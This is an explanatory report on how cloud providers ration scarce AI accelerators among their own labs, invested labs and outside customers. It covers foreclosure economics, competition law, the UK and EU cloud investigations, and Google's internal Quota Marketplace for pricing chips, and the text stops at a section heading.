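# How cloud providers divide scarce AI chips, and whether the division decides which labs lead

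## Why AI chips are rationed and who competes for them

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, but Google also designs tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon designs Trainium. Frontier labs are the companies and research groups that develop the most capable AI models. They need hundreds of thousands of accelerators, and the independent labs mostly rent them from cloud providers, which build data centres and rent out the computing inside. The largest providers are Amazon, through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google. Together they planned to spend more than $500 billion in 2026, mostly on AI, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

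The three cloud providers still cannot supply everyone who asks. Each also develops AI products and owns shares in outside labs, so it has to divide its accelerators among its own staff, companies it partly owns and companies in which it has no stake. Allocation means deciding who gets a given stock of accelerators, and when.

### Three uses for the same chips

To train a model, a lab runs huge quantities of text and other data through it and adjusts billions of internal numbers. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. The chips work in step and must exchange results before any of them can move on, so a training run needs a large block of chips with fast links between them. The same number of chips split across twenty sites is much less useful. Amin Vahdat, who heads AI infrastructure at Google, said in an October 2026 interview that with 100,000 accelerators something is always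 broken, and that a single failure can send the whole job back to its last saved state (summarised by 张 in *谷歌AI基建主管谈* for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn).

Research experiments are smaller runs in which staff test a change to a model's data or design before using it in a full training run. Each uses little computing power by comparison, but there is no natural limit to how many a lab would like to run. Labs can also delay them, since a researcher can usually pause an experiment and resume it later.

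Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer users. Each request is small, but users choose when to send it and expect a reply within seconds. 龙 reports in *谷歌CEO最新访谈* that when Google released Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026, users went through 25 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in 72 hours, three times the figure for Gemini 3.0 over the same period. Agents, programs that carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly, increase demand further because, as Vahdat points out, no human pauses to read and think between calls.

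Specialised chips could separate these uses. In 2026 Google split its eighth-generation TPU into the 8t for training and the 8i for serving. But its engineers left each version able to do the other's work, less efficiently, because otherwise Google would have had to forecast demand for each use separately over a chip's six-year life. A chip that serves customers could therefore run experiments instead, and someone has to decide which it does. Vahdat expects serving to take at least half of all computing. Serving brings in money now, while training and experiments may produce a better model next year or nothing at all, and no simple accounting rule compares the two.

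In April 2026, John Collison, president of the payments company Stripe, interviewed Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, in Cheeky Pint's *The history and future of AI at Google, with Sundar Pichai*. Collison asked how Google compares projects as different as YouTube's recommendations and driverless cars. Pichai replied that he felt the question "today more than ever" because of TPU allocation.

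### The claimants

Internal teams are the provider's own research and product groups. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is one example. Pichai mentioned that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car business, also needs TPUs.

Invested labs are outside developers in which the cloud provider holds a stake. Amazon and Google both hold stakes in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and both sell it computing under long contracts. The investor Elad Gil, Collison's co-host on Cheeky Pint, put Google's stake at roughly ten per cent.

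Outside customers are buyers in which the provider holds no stake, ranging from a bank that wants a chatbot to the provider's direct competitors. Meta, which trains its own models, is an outside customer of Amazon. However, MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* highlights a Meta deal for Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, which does not draw on Amazon's supply of AI chips.

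The classes describe a lab's relationship with a provider, so the same lab can be in different classes for different providers. OpenAI is an invested lab for Microsoft but would be an outside customer for Google. Some companies don't fit the classes neatly. Google owns part of Stripe, for example, and Stripe uses Google Cloud, but Stripe is not an AI lab. The classes are still useful because the provider earns differently from each. An outside customer pays rent. An invested lab also pays rent, and the provider's shares in it gain value if it prospers. An internal team pays no outside money, but the provider keeps everything its work eventually earns.

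### Why a higher price does not end the shortage

In a textbook market a shortage cures itself. The price rises, some buyers give up, and the high price draws in new supply.

New supply is slow to arrive, and almost none can be added in the next year or two. In April Pichai listed the bottlenecks: first wafer starts (the number of silicon discs on which chip factories can begin work), then building permits, then components, above all memory. Accelerators depend on a fast type of memory that only a handful of firms make, and Pichai saw "no way" for the leading ones to expand dramatically in the short term. He added that Google could not find enough electricians either. Collison concluded that no profit motive would fix the memory supply of 2026 or 2027. Amazon's accounts partly support him. According to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*, higher prices for memory and other components added $20 billion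 to the company's expected 2026 spending, and Andy Jassy, its chief executive, still told investors in July that capacity would fall short of demand in both 2026 and 2027.

Google's executives do not quite agree on which shortage matters most. Pichai called power one of the "more solvable" problems, but six months later Vahdat ranked it as the most basic limit, ahead of chips and manufacturing. They may have had different time horizons in mind. In practice a provider needs everything at once, because chips can't serve customers without memory, a finished building and a grid connection. Jassy's definition of capacity, as CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* reported it in October 2025, includes power, data centres and chips together.

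Google plans its computing supply two to three years ahead, Pichai said on the *Big Technology Podcast* in October 2026, and today's supply reflects choices he made in 2024. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) reports that he also said a new customer would find capacity for 2027 "incredibly difficult" to secure. 每经网's *谷歌CEO：公司正牺牲云业务短期收入支持前沿AI研发，2027年算力难以锁定* (2026) gives his two reasons: a data centre takes two to three years from decision to operation, and demand from agents has surged. In hindsight, he said, companies across the industry would have liked to plan for twice as much capacity. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, made the same point about lead times at a conference that month, saying, "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*, 2026).

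The stock that providers are dividing at the end of 2026 thus depends on forecasts from 2024 and on who was negotiating for supply then. A lab that has since grown faster than expected will be short of chips even if it has plenty of cash. Short-term leasing adds a little flexibility, and Google used it over the preceding year to help some of its customers. But leasing existing capacity moves it from one user to another without increasing the industry's total.

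Prices can still determine who gets the chips when supply is fixed. Collison compared memory to the oil market, where removing 20 million barrels a day means that buyers of 20 million barrels have to go without, whatever the price. Providers could in theory sell accelerators to the highest bidder, and prices do move at the margin. Amazon expects its new long-term contracts to reflect the higher cost of components, according to the summary in StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

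What blunts the price is that so little of the stock is actually for sale. Providers have promised much of it years in advance, on terms that they will not reopen because someone new offers more. "Anything we commit to a customer is sacrosanct," Pichai said in April. The volume of such promises is very large. AWS reported $578 billion of signed but undelivered business in October 2026, against sales running at $184 billion a year, as 鲍, in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, sets out. That is a little over three years of sales at the current pace. Google Cloud's $514 billion in mid-2026, against $24.8 billion of revenue in a quarter, comes to more than five years. (Both totals include storage, software and everything else the two clouds sell, so they indicate how far ahead customers book and cannot be converted into a number of chips.)

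The other reason is that an executive decides how many chips internal teams get, so those teams don't have to outbid customers. The executive may choose to lose money this way. Pichai described Google as "forgoing short-term revenues" to keep its frontier research supplied. Price determines who gets the chips left over after contracts and internal allocations.

### Committed, on-demand and spot capacity

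How exposed a customer is to the shortage depends on the terms of its access to chips. With committed capacity, the provider promises a fixed quantity by contract for a long period, often several years, and the customer pays even for hours it doesn't use. The provider can plan buildings around such a contract and borrow against it. Frontier labs want committed capacity for training because only this kind of contract secures a large block of chips in one place.

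With on-demand capacity, the customer requests a machine, pays for the time it runs and then gives it back. The provider does not guarantee that a machine will be free, and in a shortage the request fails.

Cloud providers rent out chips that would otherwise sit idle as interruptible capacity, which the industry calls spot. They offer it at a steep discount but take it back when a better-paying or higher-priority user needs it; AWS gives two minutes' warning. This works for experiments that save their progress, but generally not for products with paying users. Because spot capacity depends on idle chips, there is less of it when chips are scarce.

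Jassy has given the clearest public description of how AWS divides its stock between advance contracts and the rest. On an Andreessen Horowitz podcast released on 23 October 2026, he said that 2026 was sold out, 2027 was "largely sold out" and "a good chunk" of 2028 was gone. He said "all the big chunks" had sold, but that AWS always leaves "a certain amount" for on-demand use, for its rental servers (EC2) and for Bedrock, the service through which customers use AI models that AWS runs for them. The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says* and Reuters' *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says* (2026) contain the same wording.

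Jassy had good reason to say that customers are queueing, since he is spending about $220 billion in a year and was speaking six days before Amazon reported its results. But his claim fits what he had told investors in July on an earnings call, where a false statement can bring legal trouble. It also fits users' experience. In InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026), practitioners report difficulty in getting even ordinary EC2 machines on demand, and similar trouble at other providers. That suggests the headroom, whose size Jassy did not give, is thin or in the wrong places. He was also talking about AWS capacity in general, so his remark does not show what share of accelerators is under contract or who holds the contracts.

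Early in 2026, Amazon expected customers to commit to nearly all the supply of Trainium3, its newest accelerator, by the middle of the year. Customers had already reserved a significant part of the Trainium4 supply about 18 months before that chip's broad release, according to a trade report reposted on longform.social. A buyer who waits for a chip's general release may find that others reserved most of the supply before production began.

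### Who decides

Chips pass through several hands before a researcher gets to use one, and people ration them at each stage.

Chip makers decide how to divide their supply among cloud providers. Nvidia, for example, decides how many GPUs Microsoft and Google each get. When a provider designs its own accelerator, the shortage is instead at the factories that make the wafers and memory. Amazon intends to start supplying Trainium outside AWS in late 2027. It would then decide how many chips other companies get, while still depending on Nvidia's decisions about GPUs.

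The provider then divides what it has among its business units and its customers. At Google, the cloud business bases its plan on forecasts, signs of demand and existing commitments. Google funds that plan alongside one for its internal needs. Pichai conceded that the cloud team would say it has less computing power than it wants.

Finally, each unit divides its share among its own teams, as when a lab's leaders choose between one large training run and fifty experiments. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spends a dedicated hour each week on this allocation and can see how much computing each project and team is using.

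The allocation that matters for which labs lead is the cloud provider's division of chips among its own units and customers. The chip maker determines how many chips there are to divide, and each lab determines how well it uses its share, but the provider decides how to divide them between DeepMind and Anthropic, or between Anthropic and a company in which the provider has no stake.

Providers also disclose little about this decision. Supply contracts are confidential, except for what the parties announce or a regulator makes them disclose. A provider can move chips to an internal team without signing a contract with anyone outside. Company accounts report money by business segment, and no rule requires a provider to publish how many accelerators each claimant holds. Even in the October interview, where he was unusually open about Google's priorities, Pichai didn't estimate how much revenue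 Google was giving up, how much capacity it assigned to research or how many cloud customers had gone without.

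## Economic theory: when a provider serves its own lab, a partner or a rival

Cloud providers publish little about how they allocate chips, so this section begins with their incentives. Economists have studied such incentives for decades in other industries where a company sells an input to its competitors. The classic example is the American telephone company AT&T, which owned the local lines that its long-distance rivals needed to reach their customers.

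### Foreclosure, and the argument that it rarely pays

Foreclosure occurs when a supplier refuses to serve firms that compete with its own business, or serves them worse. A cloud provider could openly turn a rival lab away. It could also deliver the chips six months late, spread them over too many sites for a training run, or offer an older generation.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman named the broader strategy "raising rivals' costs" in a 1983 article. They pointed out that a firm can gain by making its competitors' production more expensive. The competitors then have to charge more or sell less, and some of their customers move to the firm, even if every competitor survives. Economists had concentrated on predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out competitors and hopes to recover the money later, but raising rivals' costs doesn't require that initial loss. In 1990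 Salop, Janusz Ordover and Garth Saloner showed that the strategy can work even when the rival has other suppliers. Once one supplier stops selling to the rival, the remaining ones face less competition and can raise their prices. A lab that Google turned away could still go to Amazon, but Amazon could charge more because the lab would have one fewer alternative.

Scholars associated with the University of Chicago, including Aaron Director and Robert Bork, doubted that foreclosure is usually profitable. Suppose customers would pay $100,000 for what a lab can produce with one accelerator in a year. The provider's own lab spends $60,000 on staff and other costs, so the provider earns $40,000 by keeping the chip. An outside lab does the same work for $50,000, so it could pay up to $50,000 in rent. At a rent of $45,000, both companies earn more than if the provider kept the chip. On this view,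 a supplier can collect all the available profit through the price of the input, so one that keeps the input probably does so because its own business makes better use of it.

The argument assumes the supplier can charge that price, and a cloud provider that signed a contract three years ago often can't. The chips may also be worth more to the rival than its profit this year suggests, since they may help it train a model that takes the provider's customers in two years. In principle the rival could pay for that too, but it may not have the money, and nobody knows beforehand how good the model will be. In 1990, Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole described how a supplier that has sold to one firm is tempted to sell to that firm's competitors as well, which makes the first purchase worth less. Buyers who foresee this will offer less from the start. The supplier can restore its profit by merging with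 one buyer and cutting off the others.

Scarcity makes this theory harder to apply. In the textbook case, the supplier could produce another unit for the rival, so a refusal needs an explanation. A cloud provider with a fixed stock of scarce chips has to refuse someone, so a lab that gets none can't tell from the refusal alone whether the provider wanted to hurt it.

### Recent models of AI markets

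Few economists have modelled the division of chips itself. The nearest recent work is by Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, who studies a provider that sells access to an AI model and also sells an application built on it. The provider decides how fast and reliable a service its own application gets and how good a service its rivals get. In Besanson's model it gives rivals worse service when

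α × m × s₁ × [(1 − s₁) + s₂] > p × ρ × η / q

The left side is what the provider gains by winning customers for its own application. Here α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the service, m is the provider's profit per customer, s₁ is its market share and s₂ is the share of a typical rival. The right side is the fee income the provider loses when rivals give up or go elsewhere. Here p is the access fee, ρ is the probability that a rival is active, and q is the quality of service the rival gets. How strongly rivals respond is measured by η, the percentage by which ρ falls when q falls by one per cent.

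In a made-up example, α is 0.5, m is 10, s₁ is 0.4 and s₂ is 0.1, so the left side of the condition is 1.4. If p is 2, ρ is 0.9, η is 0.5 and q is 0.6, the right side is 1.5 and the provider has no reason to treat rivals worse. If η drops to 0.3, the right side falls to 0.9 and treating rivals worse becomes profitable.

A chip shortage plausibly lowers η. A lab that gets bad service would normally move to another cloud, but it can't if the other clouds have sold out too. If it does leave, the provider loses little income because it can rent the same chips to the next company in the queue.

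That extends Besanson's argument to a market it doesn't describe. The model covers access to finished AI models and has only one provider, whereas Anthropic buys computing from both Amazon and Google. Its cost function also lets the provider serve one customer well without leaving less for another, which is impossible in a chip shortage. Besanson also rates four companies and finds conditions most favourable to foreclosure at Google and OpenAI, but many of the inputs are judgements. The paper presents the results as a comparison of risks, and they are not evidence that either company has foreclosed anyone.

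In a policy essay accompanying Besanson's paper, Besanson and Celani (2026) argue that foreclosure will often take the form of worse service and steering, which posted prices would not reveal. They also describe an "open early / closed late" pattern, in which a supplier gives generous access until customers depend on it and then tightens the terms. Controlling one term of a deal may just move the problem to another. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model an AI supplier with market power that charges both for access and for use, and find that a cap on either fee shifts profit to the other. A rule about chip prices would similarly leave a provider free to vary delivery dates.

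Combining supplier and user in one company also has advantages. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) compares a model developer and a separate company that deploys its model with a merged firm that does both. Merging removes the licence fee between them, so the deploying side has more reason to invest in adapting the model. But it also ties that side to the firm's own model when a newcomer's might be cheaper to adapt. Google's arrangement is similar in some ways, since its engineers can design TPUs and Gemini together but DeepMind has less freedom to choose other suppliers. *Contested Ground* (2025), a consultancy paper, notes that the upstream layers of the AI industry are more concentrated than the downstream ones. It leaves open whether companies integrate for efficiency or to control access to critical inputs, and the same company could have both motives.

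### One accelerator for one year

A simpler model fits the chip problem more directly. Take one accelerator for one year, and let v be what it is worth to the provider if its own teams use it, after power and other running costs. If the provider rents the chip out, it earns a margin m after the same costs. If it owns a share a of the customer, and having the chip raises the customer's value by g, the provider also gains a × g. If the customer uses the chip to take business from the provider's products, the provider loses d. A provider that cares only about profit keeps the chip when

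v > m + a × g − d

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that part of m is the provider's own money, because a lab spends much of the provider's investment on the provider's computing.

The following numbers are illustrative, in thousands of dollars.

| Who uses the chip | Calculation | Worth to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's flagship model team | v | 30 |
| An invested lab | 16 + 0.14 × 60 − 5 | 19.4 |
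| A rival lab with no ties to the provider | 20 − 5 | 15 |

The invested lab pays a lower margin than the rival, as a large buyer with a long contract might, but the provider's 14 per cent stake more than makes up the difference. Supplying either lab is still worth far less to the provider than supplying its own flagship team. But if the flagship team has what it needs and the next internal claimant is a group with a speculative experiment worth 18, the provider gives the chip to the invested lab, because supplying that lab is worth 19.4.

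In the model, a provider therefore serves its flagship projects first, and its exploratory research loses chips to paying partners. The provider divides its stock because the value of internal projects falls as it works down its list. If v fell evenly from 30 for the first chip to 10 for the last, internal teams would keep 53 per cent of the stock and the invested lab would get the rest.

The prediction that a provider will serve its flagship model first is a weak test of the theory, because executives who ignored profit and simply liked the model would do the same. The prediction about exploratory research is more informative, and the dispute over chips inside Google involves this kind of trade-off.

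The ranking below the flagship changes easily with the assumed numbers. Elad Gil roughly estimated Google's stake in Anthropic at ten per cent. With that stake, the invested lab would be worth 17, and the speculative experiment would keep its chip. A bank that wants a chatbot takes no business from the provider's own models, so its d is zero, and with the rival's margin of 20 it would outrank the invested lab. Whether a customer competes with the provider may therefore matter more than whether it is a partner.

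Both d and g also depend on what the customer would do if the provider turned it away. If a rival that Google turns away can rent the same computing from Amazon the next day, Google loses the rent without preventing any harm to itself. In a shortage, the rival may have nowhere else to go, in which case d is no longer zero.

In the model, foreclosure also differs from ordinary scarcity. If the provider is choosing only between the rival and its own speculative experiment, the rival's 20 exceeds the experiment's 18, but subtracting the harm to the provider's products leaves the rival with 15, so the provider keeps the chip. This is foreclosure, because the provider would have served the rival if the two did not compete. If the choice is instead between the rival and the flagship team, at 30, the rival loses whether or not the provider counts the harm, which is ordinary scarcity. The rival is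 refused in both cases, and only someone who knew v and d could tell them apart.

The Chicago argument also applies here. The rival can outbid the experiment for the chip by offering a margin above 23, or the flagship team by offering one above 35. If the chip is worth 40 to the rival, some price suits both the rival and the provider. When they don't find it, the reason may be old contracts, tight budgets and uncertainty about v more than any wish to exclude the rival.

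### What the model leaves out

Much of the stock of chips is already under contract. If a provider has promised a chip to the rival, it would gain 15 by giving it to the flagship team instead, so it would lose overall if the penalty for breach were above 15. The model therefore applies mostly to unbooked capacity and to what a provider agrees to when contracts come up for renewal.

A provider that took back chips it had promised to one lab would also alarm its many other customers with long contracts, and it would probably have to offer the next lab better terms. Reputation does less to protect a lab with no contract, since the provider can say it has no chips left without breaking a promise.

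An executive under pressure from investors to show growth may also favour a sale even when v is somewhat higher, because cloud revenue appears in the accounts every quarter and the value of an internal experiment does not. Pichai's willingness to forgo short-term revenue suggests that this pressure has limits at Google. Investors may also care more about whether Gemini leads, in which case they would favour keeping the chips for Google's own lab.

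Providers also learn from the labs they serve. A lab that trains on a provider's chips finds faults in them and shows the provider's engineers what the next generation needs. The provider may see how the lab uses its machines. In a 2025 report on partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers, US Federal Trade Commission staff drew attention to this kind of access to sensitive information. What the provider learns makes the sale worth more to it, but the lab gives up information on top of the price it pays.

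Counting one chip at a time is a simplification. A training run needs one large linked block of chips, so the last chip in the block may be worth far more than the first. Providers probably allocate whole clusters for months or years at a time. If so, chips will be divided in larger blocks than the 53 per cent above suggests, and a small difference in estimated value could decide who gets a whole building's chips.

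### What competition law requires of a supplier

American companies may generally choose whom they deal with. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell it lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court ruled against the larger company, which had no good business reason to refuse the sales. In *Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the outer boundary of liability. A lab relying on *Aspen Skiing* would have to show similar conduct, ideally that a provider ended a profitable arrangement and lost money by doing so. That is difficult to show in a shortage, because a provider with a queue loses nothing by turning one customer away.

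European law is somewhat more open to such claims. Under the 1998 *Bronner* judgment, which concerned a newspaper that wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network, a dominant company must share its infrastructure if the other firm can't do without it, the refusal is likely to eliminate competition from that firm, and the owner has no objective justification. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice relaxed this test in a case about Android Auto, Google's software for using phone apps in cars. It held that when a company built a platform for others to use as well, refusing access can be unlawful even if the platform isn't indispensable. A public cloud fits that description better than a cluster built for a company's own researchers. But Google could make Android Auto work with one more app without removing another, while in a shortage it can't give accelerators to one customer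 without withholding them from another, so a real shortage looks like a strong justification for refusing.

A lab would first have to show that the provider is dominant. AWS has about 28 per cent of the world cloud market, Azure 21 and Google Cloud 14, according to Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*. EU courts presume dominance only from about 50 per cent, so the lab would need to argue for a narrower market, such as large blocks of linked accelerators, or find other evidence of market power. Counting AI models wouldn't show whether a provider is dominant, because several competing models may depend on the same cloud provider or accelerator supplier (*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, 2026).

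Self-preferencing means treating one's own products better than competitors' products. In 2024 the Court of Justice upheld a €2.4 billion fine on Google for displaying its own shopping service more prominently than competing services in search results. The Court relied on the particular circumstances, including Google's hold on search traffic, and did not hold that every dominant company must treat competitors as well as itself. No court appears to have applied this reasoning to a company that gives its own researchers more chips, and it is very ordinary for a company to favor itself in using its own equipment.

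Lawyers disagree about whether AI needs new rules. ICLE, an American law and economics institute, thinks AI raises familiar debates about vertical integration and self-preferencing. *Antitrust & AI supply chains* argues for early action because keeping a market open to competition is far easier than reopening it. The Google Shopping case supports that argument, at least on timing, because the final judgment came 14 years after the European Commission opened the case in 2010, while a chip generation lasts a year or two.

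### The UK and EU cloud investigations

Regulators in Britain and the EU have investigated cloud providers, but mainly over how hard it is for customers to leave.

In July 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished investigating the cloud market and found that Amazon and Microsoft, each with up to 40 per cent of UK spending, had significant market power. It objected to egress fees (charges for moving data out of a cloud), technical barriers between clouds, and Microsoft's practice of charging rival clouds more for its software. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider investigating both companies for "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on them.

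The CMA took a milder approach to cloud services. According to its *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), Amazon and Microsoft agreed in March to drop egress fees for UK customers who switch provider, lower them for customers who use several clouds, and offer direct links between their data centres. These commitments are not binding, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*. In The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*, Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, called the approach "sensible and pragmatic", while Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud company, warned that such promises are hard to enforce.

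The CMA reviewed progress on 16 October 2026 and concluded that AWS and Microsoft could do more (Reuters, *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers*, 2026). On 19 November it asked for evidence about the systems that control who may use a cloud account, and about Kubernetes, a widely used program for running applications across many machines (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). It has separately proposed to designate Microsoft's business software, with a final ruling due by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026).

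The EU has gone further with its Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. Cloud providers had not been covered because the usual test counts users, and those of a cloud that sells mostly to companies are hard to count. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations of AWS and Azure under a different procedure, and on 8 December 2026 it designated both as gatekeepers. *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites their size, their lasting lead and the difficulty of switching, and adds that large investments in AI reinforce all three. The companies have six months to comply, and fines can reach ten per cent of worldwide turnover.

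Kirkwood identifies two duties that clearly apply to clouds. A gatekeeper must let users switch between software services reached through its platform, and it must let them move their data out continuously. Few of the other duties were written for clouds, and a third investigation, into whether the DMA suits the cloud market, is still open. The DMA's ban on self-preferencing covers rankings such as search results, and its duty to give fair access covers app stores, search engines and social networks. Neither obliges AWS to give a rival lab a fair share of its accelerators. One provision that does affect the relationship between clouds and labs bars a gatekeeper from using its business customers' non-public data to compete with them.

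Easier switching should still help labs somewhat. In Besanson's terms, it raises η, so a provider that treats a customer badly stands to lose more. The effect will be small as long as other clouds have no chips to offer.

Foo (2026), in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*, reported that Amazon said it would challenge the EU decision in court and that Microsoft criticised regulators for ignoring Google Cloud's growing power. Microsoft has an obvious interest in making this complaint, and Google Cloud is the smallest of the three. But the complaint has some force for accelerators, since Google openly puts its own lab ahead of some cloud revenue, and its cloud is the one the Commission left out.

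## Technical documentation: how Google prices chips among its own teams

The economic models depend on what a chip is worth to a provider's own teams, which no provider publishes. Google has, however, explained how it weighs its teams' competing demands. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, July 2026) describes an internal market where teams spend artificial money on training chips. Its authors include Amin Vahdat, Google's head of AI infrastructure. They know the system well, but they also built it and chose which results to publish.

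### Static pools

Google's older method, which it still uses for part of its fleet, splits AI chips into pools, one for each business unit. Every quarter or half-year, planners ask what each unit needs, rank the requests and negotiate. Administrators in each unit then assign chips to teams, and these allocations stay mostly fixed until the next round.

The method relies on forecasts that nobody can make well. A research team may need many chips before a conference deadline and few afterwards. If it returns chips early, it may not get them back, so it has a reason to keep them. To give a team more chips in the middle of a quarter, an administrator has to take them from another team. Sivan and colleagues add that company planners know which products matter most but not which jobs can wait, while engineers know their own jobs but can't compare them with other units' work. Jobs in one pool often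 can't easily use idle chips in another.

Google had tried internal prices before. In 2009, Stokely and colleagues described a market for general computing resources in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*. If one resource was much cheaper than another, a team could bid for it and redesign its program to use more of it. Former employees also remember a credit market at Google Brain, a research group that later became part of Google DeepMind.

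### From market weights to chips

In the Quota Marketplace, each business unit still has a pool, but the number of chips in it changes from minute to minute. Company-level administrators give each pool a market weight, W, that sets its total purchasing power. The pool's own administrators then distribute credits to their teams at a steady rate. If a pool issues C credits an hour, each credit is worth W/C in a company-wide standard unit. For example, if a pool with a weight of 60 issues 600 credits an hour, each is worth 0.1. If it issues 1,200, inflation halves the value of each credit to 0.05, so a business unit can't gain chips by issuing more credits.

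Sivan and colleagues consider it an advantage that administrators can raise one team's income without cutting anyone else's credits, but the other teams still lose chips. If a team receives 150 of its pool's 600 credits and administrators double that to 300 while the others keep their 450, the team's share of the pool's purchasing power rises from 25 to 40 per cent and the others' combined share falls from 75 to 60 per cent. The change is easier to make because administrators don't have to name the team that will lose out.

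Engineers submit jobs as they did before, and each team ranks its own jobs in a queue. An automated bidder works down the queue, estimates what the jobs will cost and turns the team's income and savings into a bid, b, for each type of chip. The team can also set a maximum price for a job, so that a low-value experiment waits for a cheaper hour. The system then calculates the price, p, at which demand matches supply, and each team receives

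min(d, b/p)

chips, where d is the number its jobs can use. In other words, a team gets what it needs or what it can afford, whichever is smaller.

The system repeats this about once a minute, with a separate market for each chip type. Every five minutes it deducts credits for the chips each team occupied. A team may bid only what it could sustain for the next two hours, which limits price swings.

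Some business units also own chips that they bought earlier. If a pool owns s chips and buys z more from the shared stock at the market price p\*, its teams pay

p = p\* × z / (s + z)

The pool pays only for the z shared chips and spreads that cost over everything its teams use. A pool that owns no chips pays the full market price.

### Two pools and 1,000 chips

For example, two pools, A and B, might have weights of 60 and 40 and share 1,000 chips of one type. Both want more chips than they can afford, so A spends all 60 of its units and B spends all 40. The price is 100 units divided by 1,000 chips, or 0.1 units per chip, so A gets 600 chips and B gets 400.

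| Situation | Price of a shared chip | Pool A's chips | Pool B's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 60 and 40 | 0.10 | 600 | 400 |
| Weights of 60 and 60 | 0.12 | 500 | 500 |
| Weights of 60 and 40; pool A owns 200 more chips | 0.10 | 800 | 400 |
| The same, after Google withdraws 300 shared chips | 0.143 | 620 | 280 |

A pool's share of the chips depends on its weight relative to the other pools' weights, so if the company raises pool B's weight to 60, pool A loses 100 chips even though its own weight hasn't changed.

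In the third row, pool A still spends its 60 units on 600 shared chips, but it also has 200 chips of its own. Its teams therefore pay 0.1 × 600/800, or 0.075, per chip. Pool A now holds two-thirds of all the chips with 60 per cent of the total weight, so an outsider who knew the weights would also need to know which pools own chips to work out how many chips each pool gets.

The last row shows what happens when Google needs chips elsewhere. The price rises without any renegotiation, and both pools can afford fewer shared chips. Pool A loses 22.5 per cent of its holding, less than pool B's 30 per cent, because the withdrawal doesn't affect the chips pool A owns.

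Demand also affects the price and the split. If pool A's teams in the first row can use only 300 chips, pool B gets the other 700 and the price falls to about 0.057. Pool A's teams spend 17 units and save the remaining 43 for a busier time. In a static pool, they would have had little reason to give up the unused chips.

### Fuller pools, with or without prices

Sivan and colleagues compare the use of one popular chip type in a marketplace pool and a static pool of similar size, each with hundreds of thousands of chips. On average, jobs occupied 93 per cent of the chips in the marketplace pool and 75 per cent in the static one.

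They also separate prioritised use, where the company's priorities entitled a team to the chips, from opportunistic use, where a job ran on idle chips. Opportunistic use was 5.67 per cent in the marketplace pool and 33.5 per cent in the static pool. If these figures are shares of all chips, prioritised jobs occupied about 87 per cent of the marketplace pool and only 41.5 per cent of the static pool.

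Google did not assign teams to the two pools at random, so other differences between the teams may explain part of the gap. The marketplace suits jobs that can stop and restart, and these can easily use chips that would otherwise sit idle. Teams whose work can't be interrupted may prefer a static pool and keep some chips in reserve there. The measure of prioritised use probably also makes the marketplace look better than it is. The system adjusts each team's entitlement every minute to what its jobs can use, so almost any running job will count as prioritised.

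An occupied chip may also be doing little useful work, for example if it is waiting for data or repeating work after a crash. Google engineers track useful output separately as "goodput", which *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) describes for the company's internal TPUs.

Meta's experience suggests that a company can keep its chips allocated without pricing them. *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang et al., 2024) describes how Meta schedules training jobs across tens of data-centre regions. Each team has a quota and one of seven priority levels, which Meta's staff set by hand according to business priorities. A team that has used up its quota can keep submitting jobs, but they run at the lowest priority and stop when more important work arrives. Between jobs of equal priority, the scheduler favours those that have waited longer and those from teams that have recently used less. Meta allocated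 98 per cent of available GPU time to jobs.

Meta may measure this differently from Google, so the 98 and 93 per cent figures are not directly comparable. Still, much of Google's improvement could come from letting all units share one pool of chips. Prices also let teams show that one job is worth more to them than another, which occupancy doesn't measure.

Google has better evidence that prices change behaviour. When it added a new chip type to the marketplace, the price started very low because few teams had adapted their programs to it. Engineers noticed and told each other by chat and email. Without being told to by management, they moved their work to the new chip until its price nearly matched that of a comparable older one. In a separate ten-week comparison, marketplace teams took up newly installed chips almost as fast as they arrived, while occupancy in a static pool lagged well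 behind.

The market also has drawbacks. Jobs lose their chips somewhat more often than under fixed allocation, and scheduling delays waste 1.3 per cent of occupancy. In about ten per cent of cases, a team can afford chips but the ones in the location it needs are busy. In another one per cent, the chips are available but not arranged in the connected block that the job requires, because the market allocates chips by number, regardless of how they are linked.

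### Fairness relative to the weights

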